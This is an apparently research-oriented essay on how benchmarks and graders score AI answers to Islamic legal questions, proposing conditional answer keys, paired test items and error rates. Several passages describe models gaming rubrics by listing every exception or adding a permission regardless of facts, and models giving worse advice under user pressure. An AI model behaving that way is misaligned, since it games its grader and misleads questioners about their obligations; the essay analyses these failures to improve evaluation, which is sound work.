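Only one of the four tests, *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), uses questions that people asked muftis. It tests models on Arabic finance, including Islamic financial law. *SAHM* draws on fatwas about matters such as almsgiving, usury and insurance from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries, with 2,000 set aside for testing. An AI model removed greetings, titles and links from the originals, under instructions to keep the wording and legal meaning. Details such as a questioner's debts can therefore remain in the question, and the reference answer may depend on them.

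This makes SAHM the most realistic of the four, but each question appears with only one set of facts. If a mufti permitted a loan because the questioner was about to lose his home, and a model also permits it, the tester cannot tell whether the model's answer depended on that fact or would be the same for everyone.

Elbadry and colleagues gave the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a scoring guide that divides ten points as follows:

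| What the grader looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| The same central ruling as the reference fatwa, with its main justification | 4 |
| Conditions, exceptions and other limits that affect the ruling | 2 |
| No legal or factual errors | 2 |
| Clear Arabic | 1 |
| A direct answer in a form suitable for a fatwa | 1 |

Suppose the reference fatwa allows a man to borrow at interest only if he will otherwise lose his home and no lawful lender is available. A model replies that necessity permits the loan and explains why, but mentions neither condition. This answer would be wrong for a man who could get an interest-free loan, yet it loses only the two points for conditions and could still score eight out of ten. The grader also records whether an answer omits conditions that change the ruling, but does so separately from the score.

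A model can also earn the points for conditions by listing every exception it can generate, regardless of the questioner's circumstances, because the list will probably include the one in the reference fatwa. Elbadry and colleagues found that human fatwas were most often about 50 words long and the models' answers about 300. They interpret the extra length as a sign of uncertainty. The guide discourages long digressions only through the single point for directness.

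The researchers also considered disagreements between schools and found significant ones in 289 of the 2,000 cases, most of them about almsgiving. They write that in such cases the reference answers present the valid alternatives and the grader accepts any legitimate ruling. This is a pooled reference set, but it pools answers across schools, not across circumstances. If a Hanafi must keep to his own school, a Maliki answer misdirects him, yet the model gets full marks. The printed guide also tells the grader to compare the model's answer with the reference fatwa, so the grader may reject a valid opinion that the reference omits.

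Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score for fatwas, 9.16 out of 10, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 8.81 and GPT-5 with 8.05. A Gemini model marked the answers, which may have introduced some bias. However, Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher, 9.32, when GPT-4o marked them, and the Gemini grader's scores were close to those of two human experts on a sample of 200 answers from three of the tasks.

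The leaderboard gives only total scores, so it doesn't show how well models handled conditions. Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.84 points per answer on average. If it lost all of those points on conditions, it missed about two-fifths of the credit available for handling them.

### No credit for asking a question

A mufti's first task is to question the person who has come to him. Similarly, Atif and colleagues write that a competent AI system must notice missing information in a question about finance or social dealings and ask for it. None of the four tests gives credit for this.

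FiqhQA counts only "I don't know" as abstaining. If a model asked "Are you ill or travelling?", the grader would compare that question with the reference answer and probably mark it wrong. IslamicMMLU requires a single letter as the answer. Elmahjub and colleagues count refusals separately and regard them as fairly responsible behaviour, but a refusal, unlike a good question, ends the consultation. In SAHM, a grader may flag a reply that asks for more information as evasive.

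Atif and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they abstain when told to say "I don't know" if they have the slightest doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions, while GPT-4o answered every English question and got nearly half wrong. These results concern doubt about the law, but a model can be certain of the Hanafi rules on fasting and still need to know whether the questioner is ill.

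FiqhQA can even penalise a model for mentioning circumstances. In the abstention experiment, Atif and colleagues prompt the model to leave out unnecessary information, and they acknowledge that the grader may rate an answer only partly correct because it adds something relevant. Suppose the reference answer is that fasting in Ramadan is obligatory, and a model adds that a person whose illness would get worse should not fast. The addition is the most important part of the answer for someone with such an illness, but the grader may mark the answer down for it. The researchers leave open whether such answers should count as fully correct.

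### What the scores cannot show

| Test | What the answer key holds | What can change the accepted answer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA, by Atif and colleagues | One answer for each school | The school named in the prompt | GPT-4o, 46% fully correct in English (2025) |
| IslamicMMLU, by Abdelaal and colleagues | One correct option for 3,200 legal questions, four valid options for 800 | The school, where the question names one | Gemini 3 Flash, 89.1% on the 3,200 (early 2026) |
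| IslamicLegalBench, by Elmahjub and colleagues | One answer for each item | The book and its school | GPT-5, 67.65% averaged over 13 tasks (published February 2026) |
| Fatwa questions in SAHM, by Elbadry and colleagues | One reference fatwa, with alternatives in disputed cases | Facts in the question, which the testers never vary | Gemini 3 Flash, 9.16 out of 10 (2026) |

All the models in the last column now have successors, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems. The answer keys have the same gaps whichever model is tested.

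A model that states every school's doctrine correctly but ignores what questioners say about their own lives could get full marks on FiqhQA and on the legal questions in IslamicMMLU. A second model that is just as accurate on doctrine, but grants an exception for any hardship, however small, could do equally well, because a question about a school's doctrine mentions no hardship. The first model's answers would forbid a starving man to eat pork, and the second's would allow a man with a headache to eat it. SAHM might catch some of these mistakes, but its average score would not distinguish between the two kinds.

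To tell the two models apart, a tester has to keep the question the same and change only the questioner's situation. None of the four studies describes such a comparison. The case of the Hanafi patient who asks whether he may take heparin could serve as one. It has nine versions, the original and eight that each change one fact. A model that always answered "no" would be right in five of the nine, so even here the tester could not rely on average accuracy alone. He would also have to count how often the model changed its answer when the new fact required it, and how often it kept its answer when the new fact, such as the colour of the pharmacy door, made no difference.

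## How can a grader choose the reference set from the stated circumstances?

A test that changes only the questioner's situation needs an answer key that changes with it. If testers write each conditional reference set by instinct, two of them might accept different answers to the same question. With a fixed procedure, a jurist who disagrees with the key can point to the step he would have taken differently.

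### From the question to the set

The grader works through seven steps:

1. *List the facts.* Write down what the questioner says about himself, including anything he said earlier in the conversation, and take it as true. Note whether he wants doctrine, permission or advice. If he only asks what a school teaches, stop at the base set.
2. *Fix the school.* If he names none, either accept every school's answer or choose a default, and record the choice.
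3. *Write the base set.* These are the school's answers for someone with no special circumstances.
4. *Apply the rules that narrow it.* A rabbi may already have ruled on the matter, a Twelver's own jurist may have given a fatwa, or a temporary ban may be in force on the day the person acts.
5. *Test each possible exception.* The main ones are danger, urgent need and a temporary permission. All the conditions of an exception must hold. If it merely permits the act, add the new answer. If it makes the act a duty, remove the old answer as well.
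6. *Attach the required qualifications*, such as "and pay for the bread" or "only for five days".
7. *Score the reply* against the finished set.

The grader narrows the set before applying exceptions. A Hanafi's commitment to his school removes the Shafi'i answer, and real hardship may then bring it back. If the grader narrowed last, the commitment would remove the answer that hardship had just allowed. Some narrowing rules also block exceptions, so the grader has to check for this in step 5. For example, a rabbi's earlier ruling of "forbidden" can rule out a lenient opinion that need would otherwise make available.

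### Four people ask about the afternoon prayer

Suppose four Sunni Muslims have just prayed the noon prayer, and each asks, "May I pray the afternoon prayer now?" Three are on a three-day trip that counts as travel in both the Hanafi and Shafi'i schools. One of these travellers has come to the city for an operation and will be under anaesthetic from early afternoon until after sunset.

| Questioner | What the circumstances do | Conditional reference set |
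|---|---|---|
| Hanafi at home | Nothing | {not permitted} |
| Hanafi traveller, free all afternoon | Nothing, because travel without hardship does not let him leave his school's rule | {not permitted} |
| Hanafi traveller about to have an operation | Widen, because in real need he may follow al-Shafi'i | {not permitted, permitted with conditions} |
| Shafi'i traveller | Replace, because his own school lets travellers combine prayers | {permitted} |

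"Not permitted" stays in the patient's set because he may keep to the Hanafi rule and make up the prayer when he wakes. His entry in the answer key could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "May I pray the afternoon prayer now?", asked straight after the noon prayer |
| Kind of answer | Permission for this person |
| School | Hanafi |
| Stated facts | Three-day trip; unconscious from early afternoon until after sunset |
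| Base set | "No, its time has not begun" |
| Narrowing | He keeps to the Hanafi school; he mentions no earlier fatwa |
| Possible exception | Al-Haskafi's rule that a Hanafi may follow another imam in necessity |
| Conditions | Is the need real? Yes. Could he pray on time? No. Does al-Shafi'i permit it for him? Yes |
| Effect | Widen |
| Accepted answer A | "No. Make the prayer up when you wake" |
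| Accepted answer B | "The Hanafi school forbids it, but in your situation you may follow al-Shafi'i if you meet all his conditions" |
| Required in B | Whose opinion it is; that both his ablution and his prayer must be valid in Shafi'i law |
| Rejected answers | "Yes" with no conditions; "Yes, Hanafi travellers may combine prayers" |
| Changes that matter | The operation ends by mid-afternoon (B drops out); he follows the Shafi'i school (the set becomes {permitted}) |
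| Changes that do not matter | The name of the hospital; the surgeon's religion |
| Disputed point | Whether ablution may follow a different school from prayer; this key follows Rabbani and Kandi, who say no |
| Dates | Standing rule, no expiry |

The entry is long, but the tester can reuse most of it for the other three questioners. The row for disputed points matters most to a later reader. A jurist who agrees with Thanawi that ablution and prayer are separate acts would change what B requires, and that row shows him where to make the change.

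### What the four answers reveal about a model

The simplest scoring rule gives a reply one point if it is in the reference set and none if it isn't. A model that forbids everyone to pray early answers all three Hanafis correctly and the Shafi'i incorrectly, so it scores 3 out of 4. A model that tells everyone "Yes, if you meet al-Shafi'i's conditions" is correct for the patient and the Shafi'i, so it scores 2 out of 4. (A bare "yes" would score only 1, because the patient's answer needs the conditions.) If the reference set instead pools every answer in the table, both models score 4 out of 4.

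Conditional sets are therefore an improvement, but membership scoring can still give full marks to a model that ignores hardship. If the model applies only each school's rules for travellers, it answers "no" to the three Hanafis and "yes" to the Shafi'i, and every answer is marked correct even though the operation made no difference to it.

This will happen with any question where the circumstances widen the set. Any answer *a* from the base set is also in the wider set:

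*a* ∈ R(q, f, c₀) ⇒ *a* ∈ R(q, f, c)

When the questioner's circumstances only add accepted answers to the base set, a model that always answers from the base set never loses a point. The more questions of this kind a test includes, the higher a model can score while ignoring the circumstances. Suppose that in a test of 100 questions, the circumstances widen the set in 60, leave it unchanged in 20 and replace the only accepted answer in 20. A model that knows the base rules and ignores every circumstance scores 80%.

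#### Credit for the added permission

One remedy is to split the point. On a widened "May I?" question, the model gets half a point for any accepted answer and half a point for mentioning the permission that the questioner's circumstances add. The model that ignores hardship now drops to 3½ out of 4.

A model could try to earn the extra half by ending every reply with "in real need, you may follow another school". The grader should give credit only when the model applies the permission to the questioner, for example by saying that he may pray early because he will be unconscious all afternoon. The general remark is true, so the grader should not penalize it when a Hanafi at home asks.

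#### Pairs that differ in one fact

The two Hanafi travellers differ only in the operation. If the tester gives credit only when a model answers both correctly, including the added permission, a model that gives everyone the same answer gets no credit. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random gets, on average, half of the single questions right but only a quarter of the pairs.

Each set of pairs should include some in which the changed fact, such as the hospital's name, has no legal effect. Otherwise a model could score well by changing its answer whenever the wording changes.

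Recent tests in other fields use this design. Each pair in *PairPref* (2026) keeps a user's lasting preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that an assistant should follow the preference in one version and set it aside in the other. The candidate replies include one that departs from the preference and says so, and one that departs without saying so. A grader of legal answers needs the same distinction, because "You may" and "Your school forbids it, but you may" can recommend the same act. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies the method to 8,000 short cases in Chinese criminal law. Some of its tests change facts that should alter which statutes apply, then check whether the model's prediction changes appropriately.

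#### Two error rates

Two separate rates distinguish a model that permits too much from one that forbids too much:

- *Undue leniency* is the share of questions with no permission in the reference set on which the model nevertheless permits the act.
- *Undue strictness* is the share of questions with a permission in the reference set on which the model does not tell the questioner about it.

Two of the four prayer questions fall under each rate.

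| Model | Conditional sets | Pooled set | Undue leniency | Undue strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forbids | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Always permits, with conditions | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Knows the travel rules, ignores hardship | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Knows the travel rules and applies the hardship rule | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

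Only the last two columns separate all four models.

Some unduly strict answers are much more serious mistakes than others. If the model tells the patient to make up his prayer, it gives one acceptable answer but omits another. If it tells a starving man not to eat pork, he may die. The tester should therefore report widened and replaced questions separately, and could also weight mistakes by the harm they would do. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) estimates the cost of using a tax system by pricing its mistakes according to real penalties for tax errors. Religious law sets no such prices, so the tester would have to justify the weights.

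### Do graders make use of context?

The procedure assumes that a grader who is told the circumstances will take them into account. Research on whether graders do so began with two studies in 2024.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 questions from five language model test sets and found 1,881 that three models all classified as too vague to answer well without more context. They supplied the context as short follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the user has high blood pressure. People and model judges then compared answers from pairs of models, with and without the context.

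With context, agreement among model judges rose by about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Agreement among people rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest of those gains was statistically significant. Some rankings also reversed. Without context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, but when both the models and the judges had the context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%.

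The context changed the answers as well as the judging, so either could have caused that reversal. Malaviya and colleagues separated the two by giving context to the judges alone. The model judges then reversed their ranking in all three pairs of models, but people did not reverse theirs in any. Model judges therefore reacted more strongly to context, but this does not show that they used it better. Agreement is also a weak measure of correctness, since five judges can agree on a wrong answer.

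Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested correctness more directly. Their Reasonable Preference Reversal data contain over 20,000 paired items. Each pair has one request and two replies, and the better reply in one context is the worse one in the other, so a judge that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when the context was a short criterion, such as "considers the economic impact". Its accuracy fell to 75% when the context was a story about the user, from which the judge had to work out what mattered. People scored 97% and 95% on small samples. An answer key should therefore specify which answers a model judge should accept, not just include the patient's story.

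Pitis and colleagues also show mathematically that a judge's error has two sources. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two replies, and let a hat mark the judge's estimate. If the true circumstances are c and the judge believes they are ĉ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even with the correct circumstances. The second is the effect of getting the circumstances wrong. For the prayer question, a judge might notice the patient's upcoming operation but not know the Hanafi rule on need, or know the rule but overlook the operation. A tester can measure the two terms separately by giving the judge the correct list of facts in half the trials.

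#### Later studies

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge to rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 to 3 once the judge saw the user's circumstances. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same scale to 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When the judge also saw what users had revealed in earlier conversations, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations previously rated safe were rated unsafe.

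These results support including earlier messages in the list of facts. But both studies relied on model judges, and a judge that reads a list of illnesses may simply become more cautious. Neither study shows that the judge would also become more permissive when the circumstances justify it, as they do for the patient.

The best evidence on that point suggests that model judges adjust too little when the definition of "unsafe" changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model judges with altered definitions. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information on a sensitive subject unsafe. On one multilingual set of prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. They performed about as well with no definition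 as with the standard one, which suggests that they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well. A grader of legal answers could similarly ask whether a reply matches description A, description B or neither, rather than whether it is correct in Islamic law. Nobody has shown that this works for religious law, but it gives the judge less opportunity to substitute its own opinion.

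Reward models, which score replies during training so that another model learns to produce high-scoring ones, have similar trouble. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), the best reward model picked the reply that suited a user 75% of the time, even with full information about the user's values and preferred style. The researchers had chosen examples in which that information always identified the right reply. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the problem with a flip rate. It takes cases that the reward model gets right, reverses the context so that the other reply becomes better, and counts how often the model changes its choice.

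### Scoring guides written for one question

The answer-key entry for the patient can also become a scoring guide. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form. Each question has its own list of criteria, with positive weights for things a reply should do and negative weights for things it should not. A model checks each criterion, and the weighted result becomes the reward in training. For the patient, the guide might be:

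| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives accepted answer A or B | +4 |
| Tells him that he may follow al-Shafi'i in this situation | +3 |
| States that his ablution and prayer must be valid in Shafi'i law | +3 |
| Claims that the Hanafi school itself lets travellers combine prayers | −6 |

"No, make it up when you wake" earns 4 points, and a full version of answer B earns 10. For the Hanafi who is free all afternoon, the same permission is a mistake, so its weight must be negative. A single guide for all questions, like the one in SAHM, cannot change the weight in this way.

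Several studies from 2026 suggest that such guides help most when people write them. In *RubricRAG* (2026), guides that people wrote for individual questions helped model judges more than general guides or no guide. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that judges reached about 85% accuracy overall with guides written by people, but at best the high fifties with guides that models wrote for themselves. On safety questions, where the human guides stated explicitly when a model should refuse, accuracy rose from 25–30% to over 90%.

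A model trained on fatwas with these guides might learn to sound like a careful mufti before it learns the conditions. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about four-fifths of its 402 requests, which had an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, and used the rest to check the model's progress. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unsolved. A model trained on fatwas might also learn to offer the Shafi'i permission to everyone, because that sentence often earns points. Training on pairs would discourage this, since the same sentence would lose points in the other version.

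### A table of yes-or-no facts

A programmer can turn the law into a table instead of asking a model to judge each case. *Al-Ghasali* (Abdelwahab, 2026) presents such a system for Islamic law. The system treats a chapter of law, such as purification or prayer, as closed, meaning that a fixed list of facts decides every case. With *n* true-or-false facts, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. The system works out the ruling for each situation in advance, then answers each case by looking up its row.

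Three facts are enough to choose the reference set for the prayer question. Let S mean that the person follows the Shafi'i school rather than the Hanafi, T that he is a traveller, and H that he has real hardship. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false.

| S | T | H | May he pray early? | Questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hanafi at home |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hanafi traveller, free all afternoon |
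| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hanafi traveller about to have an operation |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shafi'i traveller |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Abdelwahab's method treats a fact as a condition if all the rows with a "yes" share it. Here those rows all have T = 1, so travel is a condition. The remaining facts give two alternative causes, following the Shafi'i school (S) or having real hardship (H), so the table reduces to "T, and either S or H". The table covers only permissions that depend on travel. It would need another column for illness to represent a scholar who, like Nadwi, also lets sick people combine prayers at home.

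The system can also handle rules about order. The Shafi'i school requires ablution to follow a fixed order, but a table of completed washings would not show which came first. Abdelwahab adds a fact for "in the right order", which changes to 0 as soon as the user enters a step too early.

A language model then explains the ruling, using only words the system allows. In Abdelwahab's example of dry ablution, which uses dust when there is no water, the model can produce only "valid" and the reasons the table supplied. Abdelwahab proves that under these restrictions the model cannot contradict the table or invent a reason. The proof does not show that the user entered the right facts or that the table states the law correctly.

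#### Where the table runs out

The number of rows doubles with every new fact. Ten facts need 1,024 rows and twenty need 1,048,576. Abdelwahab reduces this by dividing a chapter into smaller tables that each pass one yes or no to the main table. Twenty facts in four groups of five would need four tables of 32 rows and a main table of 16, or 144 rows in all. This works only if the main table needs just a single yes or no from each group. Looking up a row is fast even in a large table, but somebody has to write the rules correctly and check them.

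The table also gives one verdict where the reference set may hold several answers. The patient's row contains a 1, which omits that he may still follow the Hanafi rule. A grader can fix this by storing a whole reference set in each row, with its qualifications. The restrictions on wording are harder to reconcile with qualified answers. Abdelwahab excludes connecting words such as "but", "however" and "although" to stop the model from undermining a verdict. The best answer for the patient is "The Hanafi school forbids it, *but* you may follow al-Shafi'i", which the system could not produce in that form.

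The hardest part is deciding whether each fact is true. T follows from the length of the trip and the planned stay, but H requires judgment. An operation that lasts all afternoon is an easy case, but a three-day training course is harder to judge, and Rabbani did not accept it. Abdelwahab argues that jurists fit new situations, such as space travel, into existing categories, so the list of facts never needs to grow. If so, the difficulty lies in fitting the situation to a category, which happens before anyone consults the table.

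A language model may not fill in H reliably. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models whether legal wording covered each of 138 scenarios, with nine wordings of each question. The model gave the same answer all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Newer models may be more consistent, but a tester should present the facts to any model in several wordings before relying on it.

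### Tables, experts and model judges compared

| Method | Main cost | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule table | Writing the rules and keeping them up to date | A correct lookup based on a wrong fact |
| Expert-written key | An expert's time on every question | A missing answer or an unrecorded dispute |
| Model judge | Checking its marks against an expert's | Applying its own idea of the right answer |

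Tax law gives some idea of how much upkeep tables need. *Law And Order* (2026), which tests how well current models turn tax rules into programs, describes a solver for US tax returns that grew from 14,114 lines of code for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025. Three new forms account for most of the increase. The law of prayer changes far less often, so a table for it would take less work to maintain. Commercial law and temporary rulings would be closer to tax law in how often their tables need updating.

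Expert-written keys are also expensive because each task can need many criteria. Tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026) have 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints each. Using experts only once could save money. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes spending a fixed budget on expert grading, turning the results into weighted criteria, and checking that these reproduce the experts' ranking before using them in training. Its pilot applied general criteria to rewritten search queries, so it is not evidence that the method works for law.

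The three methods suit different steps. Experts should decide which answers are acceptable and on what conditions, because only they can settle that. A small table can then map the recorded facts to the right set. A model judge is most useful at the end, for checking whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly uses programs to check whatever has an exact answer and a model to judge the rest.

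In a written test, the tester can also skip the least reliable step, extracting the facts from the question. He invented the patient, so he already knows that S is 0 and that T and H are 1, and can record these values in the key. Extraction is necessary only for questions from real people.

Before using a model judge, the tester can try it on the four questioners with three fixed replies: "no", "yes", and "yes, if you meet al-Shafi'i's conditions". The tester knows the correct mark for each of the twelve pairs in advance. The judge should accept six: "no" for the three Hanafis, the bare "yes" for the Shafi'i traveller only, and the conditional "yes" for the Shafi'i traveller and the patient. If it accepts the conditional "yes" for the Hanafi who is free all afternoon, it is not following the key.

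## What if the stated need is doubtful, incomplete or false?

A tester who invents a patient can stipulate that the patient is having an operation, but real questioners can exaggerate a hardship, leave out a decisive fact, or contradict themselves. Muftis and rabbis have long faced this problem because they often hear only one person's account.

### Whose word counts

IslamQA explains that in Islamic law, rules of evidence apply to judges. A mufti can question the person who asks for a ruling, but he has no witnesses to examine, so he answers based on the facts he is given.

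Hanafi jurists give the example of a husband who tells his wife "You are released", words that normally divorce her, and later claims he meant released from a rope. A mufti tells him that if this is true, he is still married in the eyes of God, but a judge goes by the ordinary meaning of the words and treats the couple as divorced.

The questioner is responsible for what he tells the mufti. In a well-known report, the Prophet warned litigants that one side might argue better than the other, and that anyone who won another person's property this way was taking a piece of fire. If a judge's verdict does not make the property lawful for a liar, a fatwa obtained with a false story can hardly do so. In Jewish law too, a ruling based on false information has no force.

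But a mufti should not accept a claim he knows to be false. Living Islam discusses an example from al-Qarafi. Malik had ruled that one sighting of the new moon starts the month everywhere, because he thought the moon became visible everywhere at the same time. Al-Qarafi had studied astronomy, knew this was wrong, and preferred the Shafi'i rule that each town follows its own sightings. An AI system can likewise check claims about the world, but not claims about a stranger's life. It should correct a patient who says that every blood thinner comes from pigs, but answer on the basis that he has a blood clot if he says he does.

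Who may judge a threat depends on what knowledge the judgment requires. The Mishnah (Yoma 8:5) lets experts decide whether a sick person needs food on Yom Kippur, the Jewish fast day, and relies on the patient's own word if no experts are present. The Talmud (Yoma 83a) adds that if the patient asks for food and the doctor thinks he can do without it, the patient's judgment prevails because he knows his own suffering. If the doctor thinks he must eat and the patient disagrees, the doctor's judgment prevails. Muslim jurists likewise accept either a person's own experience or a reliable doctor's opinion.

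Scholars, not patients or doctors, decide how serious an illness must be before the law makes an exception for it. It is less clear who should assess poverty. Judah Mintz expected the rabbi to do it, while Rabbi Abraham would leave it to the questioner. A grader should accept "My doctor says fasting will damage my kidneys" as a fact, but has to check "This is a necessity" against the facts because it is a legal conclusion.

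### One loan, four questioners

Suppose an answer key permits a loan at interest only if the borrower will otherwise lose his home and cannot find a lawful lender. Four Muslims ask whether they may take such a loan, and each adds something about his situation.

| What he adds | Will he lose his home? | Is there no lawful lender? | Answer that earns full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My car keeps breaking down" | No | Unknown | "No" |
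| "I'll lose my home without it" | Yes | Unknown | "If nobody will lend to you without interest, you may. Otherwise you may not" |
| "I'll lose my home, and nobody will lend to me without interest. My brother would, but I'd rather not owe him" | Yes | No, his brother would lend | "No. Your brother's offer is a lawful loan" |
| "I'll lose my home, and I have no way to borrow without interest" | Yes | Yes | "You may, but only as much as you need to keep your home" |

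The first man has a real need that falls below the threshold. A good reply can express sympathy, suggest a cheaper repair and explain what would change the answer, but it must not permit the loan. It also doesn't need to include a question about other lenders, since the answer is "no" whether they exist or not.

A missing fact matters only if the answer depends on it. A grader can test this by giving each condition of an exception a value *k*: 1 if the question shows that the condition holds, 0 if it shows that it does not, and ½ if the question leaves it open. All the conditions must hold, so the lowest value settles the case:

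E = min(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₙ)

The exception applies if E is 1 and fails if E is 0. If E is ½, as it is for the second man, the reply should either ask for the missing fact or cover both possibilities. Asking alone is not enough when waiting is dangerous. For example, someone who asks about driving a relative with chest pain to hospital on the Sabbath needs to be told "Go now" before being asked any questions.

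The third man contradicts himself. His brother's offer is more specific than his claim that nobody will lend to him, so the second condition gets a 0. The reply should mention the offer, because a bare "no" might leave him thinking that he could never take such a loan. If neither statement is more specific, as when a woman writes that her doctor forbade her to fast and later that he allowed it, the grader should use ½ and expect the model to ask which is right.

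The fourth man has given every fact the key requires, so a model that replies "If you have no lawful lender, you may" leaves him to apply the rule himself. The same reply would be true for the second and third men, so it does not show that the model read what any of them wrote. The grader could give it half credit for stating the rule. A reply that adds a condition about the future, such as "You may, but if a lawful lender appears before you sign, use that one", deserves full credit.

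### Do models object to a false premise?

The best available figures come from IslamicLegalBench, in which Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with a false assumption. One question asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* (advance-payment) sale, but the reference answer lists only six. Llama 4 Maverick gave eight, some of them invented.

The main result in the abstract is that six of nine models accepted misleading assumptions more than 40% of the time, with a worst rate of 86.27%. In the detailed results, only five models were above 40% when the prompts contained worked examples, and four when they did not. With the examples, GPT-OSS-120B was the worst, accepting 44 of the 51 misleading assumptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted four each.

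The examples raised the average rate at which models accepted false premises from 37.25% to 40.74%. Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that examples encourage models to copy a pattern when the models lack exact knowledge. But the rise amounts to 16 more acceptances out of 459 answers, and Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 account for 12 of them. Three models accepted slightly fewer false premises with the examples, and GPT-5 accepted the same number.

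These results are only indirect evidence about claims of hardship. Only six of the 51 questions misstate a legal condition, and the rest misdescribe a book. A model can recognise these errors if it knows the literature, and the models that accepted the most false premises also tended to score worst overall. But a model can't learn from the literature whether a stranger is about to lose his home. The right response also differs, because a model should reject a false claim about a book but normally accept a person's account of his own life. A model that challenged every premise would score perfectly on the 51 questions, but it would also challenge every borrower who described his hardship.

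The six questions about legal conditions come closest to addressing this problem, since a questioner can misstate the law as well as his situation. For example, "Since any financial difficulty permits interest, how much may I borrow?" wrongly assumes that any difficulty is enough. A model should correct that assumption even if it accepts his account of his debts.

In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) studied something closer to an appeal for leniency. They gave eight AI systems 140 everyday moral situations based on a classical collection of Islamic texts on virtue. After each system replied, the user pushed back, for instance by insisting, misquoting a religious authority or making a personal appeal ("if you cared about me you'd help"). Two AI judges rated the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (in the Prophet's manner).

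All eight systems gave worse advice on average after the pushback. Insistence and personal appeals caused the largest drops, up to 0.60. When the pushback misquoted an authority, several of the stronger systems checked the quotation and gave better advice than before. This suggests that a distressed user may sway a model that would catch a false citation. But the test covers moral advice, not the conditions of necessity, and scholars had not yet reviewed its scenarios or a sample of the judges' ratings.

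### What could training on these grades teach?

Developers already use such grades in training. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) trained models on Islamic questions in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, using an AI judge's score as the reward. Their test has one accepted answer per question, and they leave disputed questions to future work. None of the researchers discussed so far trained a model on conditional reference sets for religious law, so the predictions below are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

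A model might learn to assume a hardship that nobody mentioned. Suppose a permission earns 3 points when the questioner qualifies for it and costs 6 when he does not. If a share *p* of the training questions describe a qualifying need, a model that always adds the permission gains on average

3*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

points, which is positive whenever *p* is above two-thirds. A model that read the facts would earn more, but always permitting is easier to learn. Testers who collect mostly dramatic cases would therefore encourage it. They can include more ordinary questions or raise the penalty, and they can also deduct points when a reply attributes to the questioner a circumstance that he never stated.

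A second risk is that the model learns to respond to distress instead of need, because the two would occur together in most training questions. Testers can separate them by adding an irrelevant hardship, such as "My father died last month. May I take this loan to replace my car?" A kind reply would mention the death, but it should not change the ruling. The training set also needs questions that state a qualifying need in flat language, such as "The bank takes the house on Friday. I can only borrow at interest." If the set covers all four combinations of distress and need, a model that responds only to tone would give the wrong ruling in two of them.

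An explicit instruction may also help. Kadous and Olsen told Ansari, an Islamic assistant, that it could change how it spoke to an upset user but not what it advised. Its average drop under pressure shrank from 0.29 to 0.05. But this kind of instruction could make a model ignore a real change in the facts. If the man with the unreliable car writes back that he is about to lose his home and can borrow only at interest, the model should change its answer. A test of steadfastness therefore needs some follow-up messages that add a decisive fact and others that add only pressure.

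The third risk is that the model lists every opinion, since one of them will probably match the key. In a discussion published by the Jewish podcast 18Forty, Rabbi Aryeh Klapper asked on what basis a layperson should choose among several legitimate answers. A list that gives no basis for choosing leaves the layperson to pick at random. The grader can require the reply to identify the opinions this questioner may follow, and deduct points for each opinion it offers the questioner from outside the conditional set. The grader should not penalise a list when the set contains several answers or when the questioner asked for a survey.

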